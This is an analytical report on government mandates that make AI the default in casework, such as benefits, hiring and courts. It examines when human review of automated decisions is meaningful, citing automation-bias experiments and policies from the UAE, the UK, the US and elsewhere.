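# AI by default in public administration and what it does to human review

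## What does it mean to make AI the default, and what makes human review meaningful?

Public administration consists largely of decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, a permit or a visa, who owes tax, and whom an inspector visits. For a long time, an official read the file and decided. Since the 1960s, computers have taken over parts of that work, first with fixed rules, later with statistical scores that estimate risk from past cases, and now with language models that summarise files and draft decisions. Some governments have made these tools the default instead of just permitting them. Under such a default-on mandate, officials may still work without AI, but they have to decide to opt out, give a reason or do extra work. These governments usually promise that a person will review the results. The value of that promise depends on what the default covers and what the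 reviewer can do in practice.

### One claim, handled four ways

In an invented case, Maria, a warehouse worker who has lost half her shifts, claims a housing benefit for people who earn under 1,500 euros a month. Her latest payslip shows 1,900 euros because it includes a one-off payout for unused holiday.

In an office without AI, a caseworker opens the file, reads the payslips and notices a jump in pay. She phones the employer, learns that a payout caused it, decides that the payout does not count as regular income, and grants the benefit. She has made at least four judgements: that the figure looked odd, that it was worth a phone call, that the payout was not regular income, and that the benefit should be granted. A hurried or prejudiced colleague might have made all four badly.

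Under an adoption default, an agency uses AI for a task, or at least considers it first, unless it justifies another way. A manager well above the level of individual casework decides whether claims like Maria's suit automation at all, before anything happens to her file. The default changes that decision by moving the burden of argument from those who want to buy the system to those who want to leave it out.

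With a workflow default, the caseworker now starts each file from an AI score, draft, summary or recommendation. In Maria's file she finds "income above limit, refuse", with a refusal letter underneath and the payslips one click away. Nothing goes out until she presses a key. But she is now looking for a fault in an answer instead of working one out herself, and she may never notice the odd figure, since the summary gives 1,900 euros as fact.

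Under a decision default, the refusal takes effect without a key press unless someone acts to stop it. It may take effect after a few days in a queue that the caseworker can look through, or at once, with a right to object. If only an objection can stop it, Maria herself has to make the first human judgement on her case. She must see that the refusal is wrong and know that she can contest it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 policy documents and objects that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for review, and that the harm comes before the review does.

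The phrase "human in the loop" covers both the key press and the queue. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the phrase for this kind of vagueness and suggest plainer questions, such as whether the machine acts unless stopped or only when a person tells it to.

Dutch student grants went through both arrangements decades ago. The first was a workflow default. By the early 1980s, according to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, the computer decided and printed the letter without any official's input, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection. Dutch speeding fines followed in 1990. A camera photographs the number plate, a central agency's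 computer issues the fine, and an official looks at the case only if the driver appeals. These were simple rule-based systems, but a language model can be used in the same ways, because the type of default depends on who has to act, not on the software.

### Advice, case selection and automated decisions

AI can also enter a case at different points. Its most familiar role is to advise caseworkers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch city whose caseworkers consult a program called Avola when they assess welfare claims. Avola is a rule engine, software in which developers have written the law as if-then rules. The city stresses in its public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say.

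In case selection, officials use a system to choose whom to examine before they make any decision on the case itself. Green describes a tool in Allegheny County, in the United States, that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home and helps child welfare workers choose which families to investigate. Suppose a fraud score puts Maria among 200 claimants whom inspectors will visit. The inspector may examine her carefully and clear her, which is a real review of the outcome, but it does not undo the visit or reveal anything about the people the score passed over. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, raises the same problem with systems that pick out people for arrest and search. It notes that human assessment may lead to a suspect's release, but by then the harm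 has begun.

A decision is fully automated when no official examines the outcome before it reaches the person affected. A system that only advises officials is formally different, but if they always follow its advice, it is in effect making the decisions. The EDPS therefore proposes that organisations presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) encountered this problem in private recruitment. *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports that many employers called their tools decision support, although the ICO's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in the decision.

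### What a reviewer needs

Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence, authority and incentive to reach a different result. Rubber-stamping resembles review, but the reviewer formally approves the output without an examination that could have changed it.

These five conditions are similar to those in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024). *On the Quest* argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Authority corresponds to causal power, and an incentive is supposed to produce fitting intentions. Knowledge covers both information about the case and the competence to understand it. Time fits least closely, but it belongs partly with self-control,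 which in the paper includes the ability to stay focused on the task.

Maria's file shows what happens when one condition isn't met. A caseworker who sees the recommendation but not the payslips cannot discover the holiday payout, however long she looks. If she has the payslips but only two minutes, she will probably just check that the total matches the summary, which it does. A recruit who has never assessed a claim by hand may not know that one-off payments need a second look, even with a whole afternoon to review the file.

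Reviewers' loss of authority can be hard to notice, because the override button stays on the screen. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this for fear of scrutiny from above. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" because they only seem to let the person influence the result.

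The remaining issue is incentive. Maria's caseworker may see the mistake and have the authority to correct it, but have to write a page of reasons to disagree when approving takes one click. In workshops held by de Troya and colleagues, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation worried that caseworkers short of time might avoid departing from the Avola tool because they would have to write a justification for quality staff to check. The study had eight participants and did not observe caseworkers at work, so it identifies a plausible hazard but does not show that it occurred.

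All these failures leave the same record in the file: a name, a time and an approval. More of one condition also can't make up for the lack of another. Policy documents rarely go into this much detail. Green found that seven of the 41 policies called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely. The seven did suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm.

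A reviewer who meets all five conditions can still be wrong. An override is an official's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that officials override. Some overrides correct an error and others introduce one. Psychologists have named the main ways reviewers go wrong. Automation bias is relying too much on automated advice, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. A low override rate therefore proves very little. Officials may accept nearly every recommendation because the system is nearly always right, or because they have stopped reading.

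### Where the discretion goes, and the blame

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argue mainly that when caseworkers no longer decide what "income" means, someone else has already decided it. They start from the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for an official who deals directly with citizens and has real latitude in applying the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer leads and officials handle cases through its templates. In a system-level bureaucracy, routine cases run without these officials, and the designers, lawyers and analysts who turn the statute into software make the important decisions. They choose the definitions, settle the vague terms and link one database to another. The student grant system, for example, contained a reading of the law on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.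 A designer's misreading of a rule affects every case the system handles, not just one caseworker's files.

Before automation, officials' discretion could be arbitrary. Dutch grant officials once gave a girl less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis think that software removed much of this arbitrariness but introduced a new rigidity towards unusual cases. They also cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that full support from an expert system strongly improved the legal quality of decisions. Most of the errors arose where the system supported officials incompletely and they relied on it too heavily. Workflow defaults often create just this arrangement, which is a reason to doubt that keeping a person at the screen is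 a safe compromise.

Not all of this applies to present AI. The designers of 2002 wrote decision trees, and a court could in principle read the rule and strike it down. With a language model, the choices are made by whoever picks the model, writes its instructions and selects the documents it sees, and nobody chose some of its behaviour. The caseworker has still lost discretion, but it is harder to say who, if anyone, now has it. Careful design also cannot replace review. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO, the British regulator, does not count building a system as human involvement in a decision, because the design stage comes long before any decision about a particular person.

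Blame may also shift from the system to the person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of the cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and operators had to infer it from a tank that gave them false information. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, attention quickly turned to the safety driver, although the car's software had misrecognised the victim and the vehicle's built-in emergency braking was off.

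Errors in a benefits office surface more slowly than those in reactors and cars, and single errors rarely make headlines, but responsibility is structured similarly. If Maria loses her home after a wrong refusal, the file will contain a caseworker's name but no designer's. Green likewise argues that in government, oversight rules let agencies and vendors pass responsibility down to front-line staff.

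### From a mandate to a missed error

A mandate to use AI by default could make human review ineffective without anyone deciding to abolish it. The suspected sequence begins when the mandate raises the number of cases or justifies cutting staff, which leaves less time per case. Reviewers then start from the AI's output instead of the file, and disagreeing with it is harder for them than agreeing. After some years they lose the skill of assessing a case unaided, and errors get through.

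Reviewers have less time for each file when AI increases the number of files or the agency cuts staff. In an invented example, ten reviewers each have six hours a day for files, or 3,600 minutes in total. If 120 files arrive each day, they can spend 30 minutes on each. If an AI system prepares 1,800 files a day and the same ten people must review them all, they have 2 minutes for each. To keep the 30 minutes, the agency would need 150 reviewers, which would eliminate the saving. If the agency instead kept the original 120 files but cut the staff to two reviewers, they would have 6 minutes for each.

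Whether 6 minutes is too little depends on what filled the original 30. If the caseworker spent 24 of them typing, searching and copying figures, a system that does those chores leaves her as much time for judgement as before. At 2 minutes, she has to skip part of the review. Managers could divide the same 3,600 minutes unevenly, with 1 minute for each of 1,700 files and 19 for each of the remaining 100, but somebody must know which 100 are difficult. If the system makes that choice, Maria's file will look easy because it has a tidy summary and a figure above the limit.

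Each link in the chain is an empirical claim, and each could turn out false.

| Link | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| More cases or fewer staff | Caseload per reviewer rises after the rule takes effect | Caseload stays flat, or the agency moves freed staff into review |
| Less time per case | Logs show less time for judgement, on hard files too | Only typing and searching shrink |
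| Output becomes the starting point | Reviewers who see the output first agree with it more often than those who judge first | The order makes no difference |
| Disagreement costs more | Overrides require reasons, sign-off or minutes that approvals do not | Both take the same work, and managers leave dissenters alone |
| Skill fades | Long-term users do worse than they once did with the system off | Unaided performance holds up over years |
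| Errors pass | Reviewers approve known errors, and more wrong decisions reach the public than before | Reviewers catch most known errors |

Not all the links have to hold. A workflow default can make the output the starting point even in a well-staffed office, and a ban on overrides would be enough even if officials lost no skill. Some of the links also reinforce one another. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion piece by a social psychologist, argues that when time is short and managers reward productivity, it becomes rational for officials to go along with the system. If so, better training would achieve little while the productivity targets stayed in place.

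Skill and missed errors are the hardest to observe, because ordinary records do not contain them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes two direct tests: having staff periodically decide cases without the system, and planting errors to see whether they notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds an audit of a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the system, because an agency that studies only its overrides never looks at the cases that staff may have rubber-stamped. All of these checks require the agency to count its mistakes. De Troya and colleagues found that the city's own rights assessment of Avola gave no error rate. The assessment stated that errors happened but that the problem was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

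## Which governments make AI the default, and what do their rules require?

Very few governments have a strict mandate to use AI by default. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) comes closest, having ordered its ministries to move half of their work to AI. It assesses their leaders partly on how fast they do so. Britain has a slogan, an Australian industry association has made a proposal, and the US government's personnel office has issued guidance that makes AI easier to adopt without requiring it. These texts differ in whom they bind, what must be justified and what is measured. Most of them contain little about human review.

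### The UAE's 50 per cent target

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps on their own, such as collecting documents, checking them and issuing a result. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed also described a more modest role for AI, as an "executive partner" that would support decisions. A ministry could therefore cite the announcement to support either a workflow default or a decision default.

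During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the change and their speed in implementing it. The announcement includes no matching measure for wrong decisions and does not mention human review of results. The government does promise a phased roll-out with continuous assessment of performance and impact, and a ministry could count errors as part of that if it chose to. But a minister who slowed a roll-out because reviewers were missing errors would do worse on speed, with no stated credit for caution.

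The plan became more specific in May. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* covers a review on 12 May, which described models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". Six days later, the Cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its minister or head. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, these teams must convert at least half of federal services and operations to agentic AI and set their own targets and indicators. The Cabinet also approved training in agentic AI for 80,000 employees. The training could make reviewers better at using the tools, but it will not by itself teach a new recruit to assess a claim without them.

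Unlike a duty to justify each choice, a quota of this kind lets a ministry keep people on a particular service without explaining why. But the ministry still has to reach half, so every service it leaves alone makes the target harder to meet. The natural candidates for AI are services with many similar cases and clear rules, which include much of benefits and permit work.

Reported progress since then has been quick. Middle East AI News, a newsletter produced with AI assistance, reports that the government presented four working agents in May and in June started 90-day sprints in which 50 federal entities would build their own. Early work covered transactional services such as tax auditing and procurement. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop on using AI for strategy and policy, where Huda Al Hashimi, who presented the work, summed it up as "Human leads, AI enables", according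 to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. In September a ministerial council approved the project's move from surveying services to implementing the changes.

The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists its targets, which include cutting the time for government operations by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The second is the only target that concerns accuracy, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline. A ministry that now decides 95 of 100 claims correctly cannot raise its accuracy by 90 per cent. It could cut its errors by that much, from five claims in 100 to one in 200, but it would know this only if it already counted its errors. Gokulan does not say what share of services has been converted so far.

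Binding rules on human oversight came later, in a UAE federal decree-law reported on 8 December (Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). The law lets federal entities use AI in making decisions without amending the statute behind each function. AI may analyse and recommend, but it may not exercise discretionary powers. Entities must classify each system's risks before and during use, and provide human oversight in proportion to those risks and to the system's autonomy. They must also tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences, and those people keep their existing rights to object and to ask for a review. The entity remains responsible for the decision, so it cannot blame the software, although it could still blame the official who approved the result.

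This is a real change from April, but much depends on what counts as discretionary. The income limit in Maria's case seems to leave no discretion, so a ministry under such a law might let software apply it. But deciding whether her holiday payout counts as income takes judgement, and the question arises only if somebody notices the payout. "Proportionate" oversight could mean half an hour with the full file or a glance at a queue. The Cabinet still has to issue general regulations, which could settle this. Al Amir mentions no change to how the government assesses its ministers.

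### A British slogan and an Australian proposal

In March 2025 the British government adopted what it called a mantra: no one should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do "better, quicker and to the same high quality and standard". Out-Law's *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised £45 billion in efficiency savings in an accompanying speech and said he would send teams into every department.

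Read literally, the condition is demanding because AI must be both better and quicker, and still reach the same standard. A department that took this seriously would first have to measure how well its officials do the task, which in casework means finding out how often they get claims wrong. The mantra does not specify who should make the comparison, or what follows if nobody does. Once a manager believes that the system meets the standard, the time a caseworker spends checking its output also starts to look like time the mantra is meant to save.

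Funding could give the slogan more force than its wording does. The government published it with a review of digital spending that recommended a "digital first" approach to the next round of budgets and four new ways of funding projects. Simon Colvin, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, the firm that publishes Out-Law, expected Treasury pressure to encourage adoption. Out-Law mentions no duty to report on the slogan, so a department could stop following it without leaving a record, which makes it hard to establish whether it still guides departments.

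The Australian text is a lobbying paper. In August 2025 the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, asked the state of Victoria to adopt an "AI-First" principle. Under the heading "Default Consideration", AIIA's *AI First* (2025) would require agencies to "actively consider AI solutions" when they plan projects and buy technology. This is weaker than the duty to justify not using AI that press reports described. An agency could comply by briefly considering AI and then hiring more caseworkers instead.

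The stronger reading probably comes from the paper's history of cloud computing, which describes an American policy requiring agencies to choose cloud services unless an alternative was shown to offer better value or security. The AIIA also asks Victoria to model AI First on the state's cloud-first policy, and uses "AI-by-Default" as another name for the idea. The press therefore had some grounds for its reading, but the AIIA did not apply the "unless" test to AI. Its proposed safeguards cover ethics, privacy, sovereignty, transparency and security, but do not specify who reviews an individual decision, or how.

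Victoria appears to have taken no formal decision on AI First. In *Recommendations to Support Modernising Victoria's Digital Economy* (2026), published in May before a state election, AIIA complained that procurement reforms it had proposed in March 2025 still had no path to implementation. It also asked for a programme to speed up AI adoption, including agentic systems that escalate cases to people "only where judgement or authority is required". This goes further than considering AI by default, because it describes how the system would handle cases after an agency buys it. For routine matters it amounts to a decision default, and the system would have to recognise when a case needs judgement.

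To support this request, the AIIA cites early business deployments that resolved over 90 per cent of routine requests in seconds instead of days. A resolution rate counts all closed requests, so it would include Maria's refusal.

### Guidance that rewards the promise of review

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, issued a memo advising departments on AI in hiring. Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office's policy on federal AI, "high-impact" uses need extra safeguards, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for harm. The policy presumes that AI used for employment decisions is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the agency's action. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM considers most hiring uses, including tools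 that evaluate applicants, to be outside this category.

Under the OPM's reasoning, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work. The agency adds that a person's presence alone does not create the exemption, because the official's own review has to supply the justification. As written, this standard is fairly demanding, and stricter than only requiring an official to press a key to approve the output.

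Suppose a hiring official receives 400 applications, each with an AI summary and a score. If she opens all 400 files and works out why each got its score, she meets the OPM's description but saves little time. If she opens only the 20 with the highest scores, the score has determined which applications she reviews, and nobody has independently reviewed the other 380. The agency could still classify the tool as low-impact by pointing to her careful work on the 20. It would then be exempt from the testing and monitoring that might reveal good candidates among the 380.

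Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, thought the guidance was a positive step overall because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he told FedScoop that a tool can heavily influence an outcome without making the decision, and that agencies already use the guidance's logic to classify other systems as low-impact. Adam Starr, the OPM's chief information officer, worried instead that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. The memo reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not forbid a tool, so it is somewhat unclear how much the label was holding them back.

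None of this requires an agency to use AI, but agencies that do get a lighter procedure. The OPM also suggests that failing to adopt AI may harm the efficiency and quality of hiring, and it told agencies not to wait for new features in the government's own hiring software.

In December 2022, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued an opinion on judicial AI that treats AI output as reference material, forbids AI to decide in a judge's place, and lets users decline its help or stop using it at any time. Press reports that year claimed that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing any departure from its advice. That much stronger rule, which is often attributed to China, would make consulting AI a strict default and add work for judges who disagree with it. The opinion's published text does not support the claim of a national duty to explain, though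 a court president could still pressure judges informally, and local software might flag unusual sentences.

### The opposite default

Some governments expect people who want to use AI to justify it first. Ireland's guidelines for the public service, updated in May 2025, recommend that departments keep access to generative AI tools "restricted by default" and allow it only as an exception, with an approved business case. Staff should not use the tools until the department has assessed the risks, written a usage policy and trained staff to use them safely. In the Netherlands, the infrastructure ministry's December 2024 guidance repeated a provisional position for central government. Applications without a government contract, such as the public version of ChatGPT, were "in principle not permitted" where their use risked breaking the law, unless the provider and the user could demonstrate compliance.

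In the blog post *GenAI in the public sector*, procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells welcomes both as responsible defaults, because an organisation that wants generative AI then has to think through a specific use. He admits that enforcement will be difficult, since staff can open a free chatbot in a browser and suppliers can add AI features to software that an office already has. A software update could therefore make AI a default without any minister mandating it, for example by putting an AI summary at the top of every file.

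Both restrictions cover only generative tools, so they don't apply to fraud scores or rule engines like the Dutch city's Avola. The main Dutch concerns were privacy and copyright, and a contract could resolve many of them without making human review more careful. In April 2025, the Dutch government replaced its provisional position with one that permits generative AI under conditions. The Irish text is a recommendation, and a department can lift its own restriction by approving a business case.

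| Text | Whom it binds | What needs a justification | What it measures | What it requires of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE framework, April to November 2026 | Ministers and federal entities | Missing the 50 per cent target, in effect | Speed of adoption, time saved, output quality | Nothing specific; "Human leads, AI enables" is a slogan |
| UAE decree-law, December 2026 | Federal entities | Each system's fitness for its function | Risk of each system | Oversight in proportion to risk; no discretionary powers for AI |
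| UK mantra, March 2025 | Departments, as a political commitment | Human time on tasks that AI does better | Savings | Nothing |
| AIIA proposal, August 2025 | Nobody yet | Nothing, once an agency has considered AI | Results of pilots | Nothing on individual decisions |
| US hiring memo, August 2026 | Advises federal agencies | A decision to treat a use as low-impact | Nothing new | Independent review of data and logic, as grounds for lighter safeguards |
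| Chinese court opinion, December 2022 | Courts | Nothing; users may decline AI | Nothing comparable | The judge decides and AI output is for reference |
| Irish guidelines, May 2025 | Advise departments | Use of generative AI | Risks before use | Staff awareness of safe use, but no rule for reviewing cases |
| Dutch provisional position, since replaced | Central government | Use of tools without a contract | Legal compliance | Nothing specific to casework |

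### The supporters' case and the cloud precedent

Supporters of AI-first rules point out that people waiting in a queue suffer when agencies hesitate to adopt AI, a problem critics of automation sometimes overlook. AIIA attributes this hesitation to skills gaps, scattered pilot projects, cautious procurement and worries about privacy, bias and where data is stored. It argues that a clear principle from the top would remove ambiguity for the officials who choose technology, and that agencies could then "pilot, prove, scale", starting with small, low-risk projects. It also warns that states that start late may never fully recover the lost benefits.

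Managers have to answer for buying a system that fails, but seldom for keeping a slow manual process, so making AI optional may favour the status quo even where it serves claimants badly. AI can also save staff time. Gray Barrett, an official at the US State Department, estimates that the department's chatbot saves each user about two hours a week. If caseworkers spent those hours on difficult files, human review would improve. Supporters also expect AI to make services more consistent and accurate, which is separate from the claim that managers hesitate to adopt it.

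The AIIA's main evidence is the move to cloud computing, in which agencies rent computing power and storage instead of running their own machines. The US government adopted a cloud-first policy in 2010 and 2011, and Britain and the Australian federal government followed in 2013. Victoria committed to evaluating cloud services first for new and renewed systems, and added security guidelines and staff training. The AIIA argues that AI now raises the same fears and that the same method will overcome them. It calls Victoria's cloud policy a success and says late adopters "paid the price", but it relies more on policy documents and general benefits than on a comparison of early and late adopters.

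Even if the cloud policy was a complete success, the analogy covers only part of the problem. If an agency successfully moves the database with Maria's file from its basement to a commercial data centre, her payslip still shows 1,900 euros and the same caseworker decides what the figure means. If the move goes badly, staff soon notice a crash or an excessive bill, though a data leak might take longer to surface. But if an AI recommendation replaces the caseworker's first reading, the answer itself may change. When that answer is wrong, the office sees an ordinary refusal letter, with no crash to reveal the error.

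The burden of proof also works differently. An agency can compare two hosting offers on price, security and reliability. To show that a caseworker offers better value than an AI system, it would need error rates for both, and it may have neither. If the rule favours AI unless someone proves the alternative better, missing evidence counts in AI's favour. The version in the press reports would have this problem, but the AIIA's milder wording avoids it because it calls only for consideration.

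Adopting AI by default may also be harder to reverse than moving to the cloud. Leaving a cloud provider is expensive, but an agency can usually copy its data back. Returning to manual casework after five years of using AI requires people who still know how to do the work.

The analogy holds for much of what the AIIA proposes, such as shared contract templates, security rules and training. It is less reassuring about the pilots. The AIIA names document summaries and service triage as low-risk places to start, but a summary hid Maria's holiday payout, and triage can determine which files a person ever opens. The paper also advises supporters to stress that AI will empower people instead of replacing them, and notes that this "neutralises some of the emotional pushback". The assurance may still be sincere, but this is a reason to look for a rule that backs it, and the paper proposes none for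 the review of individual decisions.

### When there is nobody left to review

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support, because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026) writes in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. Supporters of AI in government usually promise that people will stay involved.

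Rojas was speaking mainly about IT and network tasks, and he did not propose to let AI decide farm subsidies or food benefits. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person in the loop only in an agency with good risk management, a careful analysis of its networks and continuous monitoring. He also favoured more regulation of AI. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with him and defended keeping people in the loop, arguing that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences.

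Still, the cuts Rojas described match the first step in the suspected way that mandates lead to missed errors. His safeguards suit a network, where restricted privileges limit what a faulty agent can reach and monitoring tools can detect unusual traffic. They would do less in a benefits office, where an agent can do serious harm with only the privilege of refusing claims, and a wrong refusal looks much like a correct one.

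## Do people defer to automated advice?

People follow wrong automated advice often enough to matter, but few obey it blindly. In one experiment, fewer than one in 20 Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's score against the evidence in front of them. In another, health workers accepted 90 per cent of the wrong answers from a friendly chatbot. Since these results are so far apart, people probably don't have a fixed tendency to obey machines. Whether they defer seems to depend largely on how hard the advice is to check and what they already think of the system.

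### Errors of omission and commission

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss what the system fails to flag. Maria's caseworker would make an error of commission if she approved the recommended refusal without checking the payslips, which are one click away. She would make an error of omission if the software, which normally highlights unusual payments, missed the holiday payout and she therefore assumed nothing was wrong.

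The idea comes from aviation research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. In the experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the computer could be wrong, and that the map and gauges were always right.

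The aid prompted correctly on 88 of 100 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The average numbers of correct responses were:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

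Students with the automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although they could have spotted the mistakes by checking the map or gauges. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

Still, the aided group did better overall. Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their 1999 paper that unaided participants outperformed the others, but that is true of the events the aid got wrong, not of all 100. By a rough calculation from these figures, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that students would not have watched a worse aid more closely. An agency therefore needs to know its system's error rate, a figure the Dutch city with the Avola tool did not have.

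In a second experiment, with 144 students, working in pairs, being told to verify every instruction and seeing an on-screen reminder all failed to reduce either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These were students doing a simple task, so the result may not apply to two experienced caseworkers, but it gives some reason to doubt that a second signature on Maria's refusal would help much.

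In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to give less to whatever a machine usually handles well. If she skips a check and the machine was right, nothing bad happens, so the next check seems less necessary. Her monitoring gets worse until the machine fails. She may even look at a gauge that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows.

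This account fits the students, who had to keep steering while they watched the gauges. Caseworkers similarly have other files to work through. The account also implies that if an AI system makes fewer mistakes, reviewers have more reason to stop checking and may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain, though the total number of errors could still fall.

### A score against a teacher's record

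Pilots and nuclear operators have good reason to trust the automation they use. To test whether officials defer in the same way, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

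The score and the evaluation always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a positive or mixed evaluation, and a colleague with a better score had the negative one. Following the score meant dismissing the teacher with the 4.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
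| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most people in every group overrode the score and dismissed the teacher with the poorest evaluation. Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants at rates so similar that the differences could be chance, though the experiments could have missed a gap of a few percentage points. Civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government fell over the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm at the tax authority. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of algorithm use. Among the civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could also be chance.

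Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following an algorithm more than a human expert, and they found none. But people can defer equally to both. Suppose that 4 per cent of board members would dismiss the low-scoring teacher without seeing any score, and 11 per cent do so after seeing one, whether it comes from software or from consultants. Board members then follow the algorithm no more than the consultants, but its score has still changed the outcome for seven teachers in 100. The experiment could not measure that effect because every participant received advice.

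The results suggest that the effect was small. Between 6 and 11 per cent of participants dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the poorest evaluation. Some of those who seemed to follow the score may therefore have chosen carelessly or for their own reasons. The experiment is good evidence that people can resist a score when the same table shows contrary evidence. Maria's caseworker is in a different position, because the summary she reads first leaves out the fact that would change her mind.

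The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common Moroccan name. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6 per cent against the Dutch one. This is modest evidence, since the difference passes the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. There was no sign that algorithms made the bias worse. The figures were 12.9 and 6.2 per cent with consultants and 11.6 and 10.6 per cent with the algorithm, although the experiment was too small to establish that the two gaps differ.

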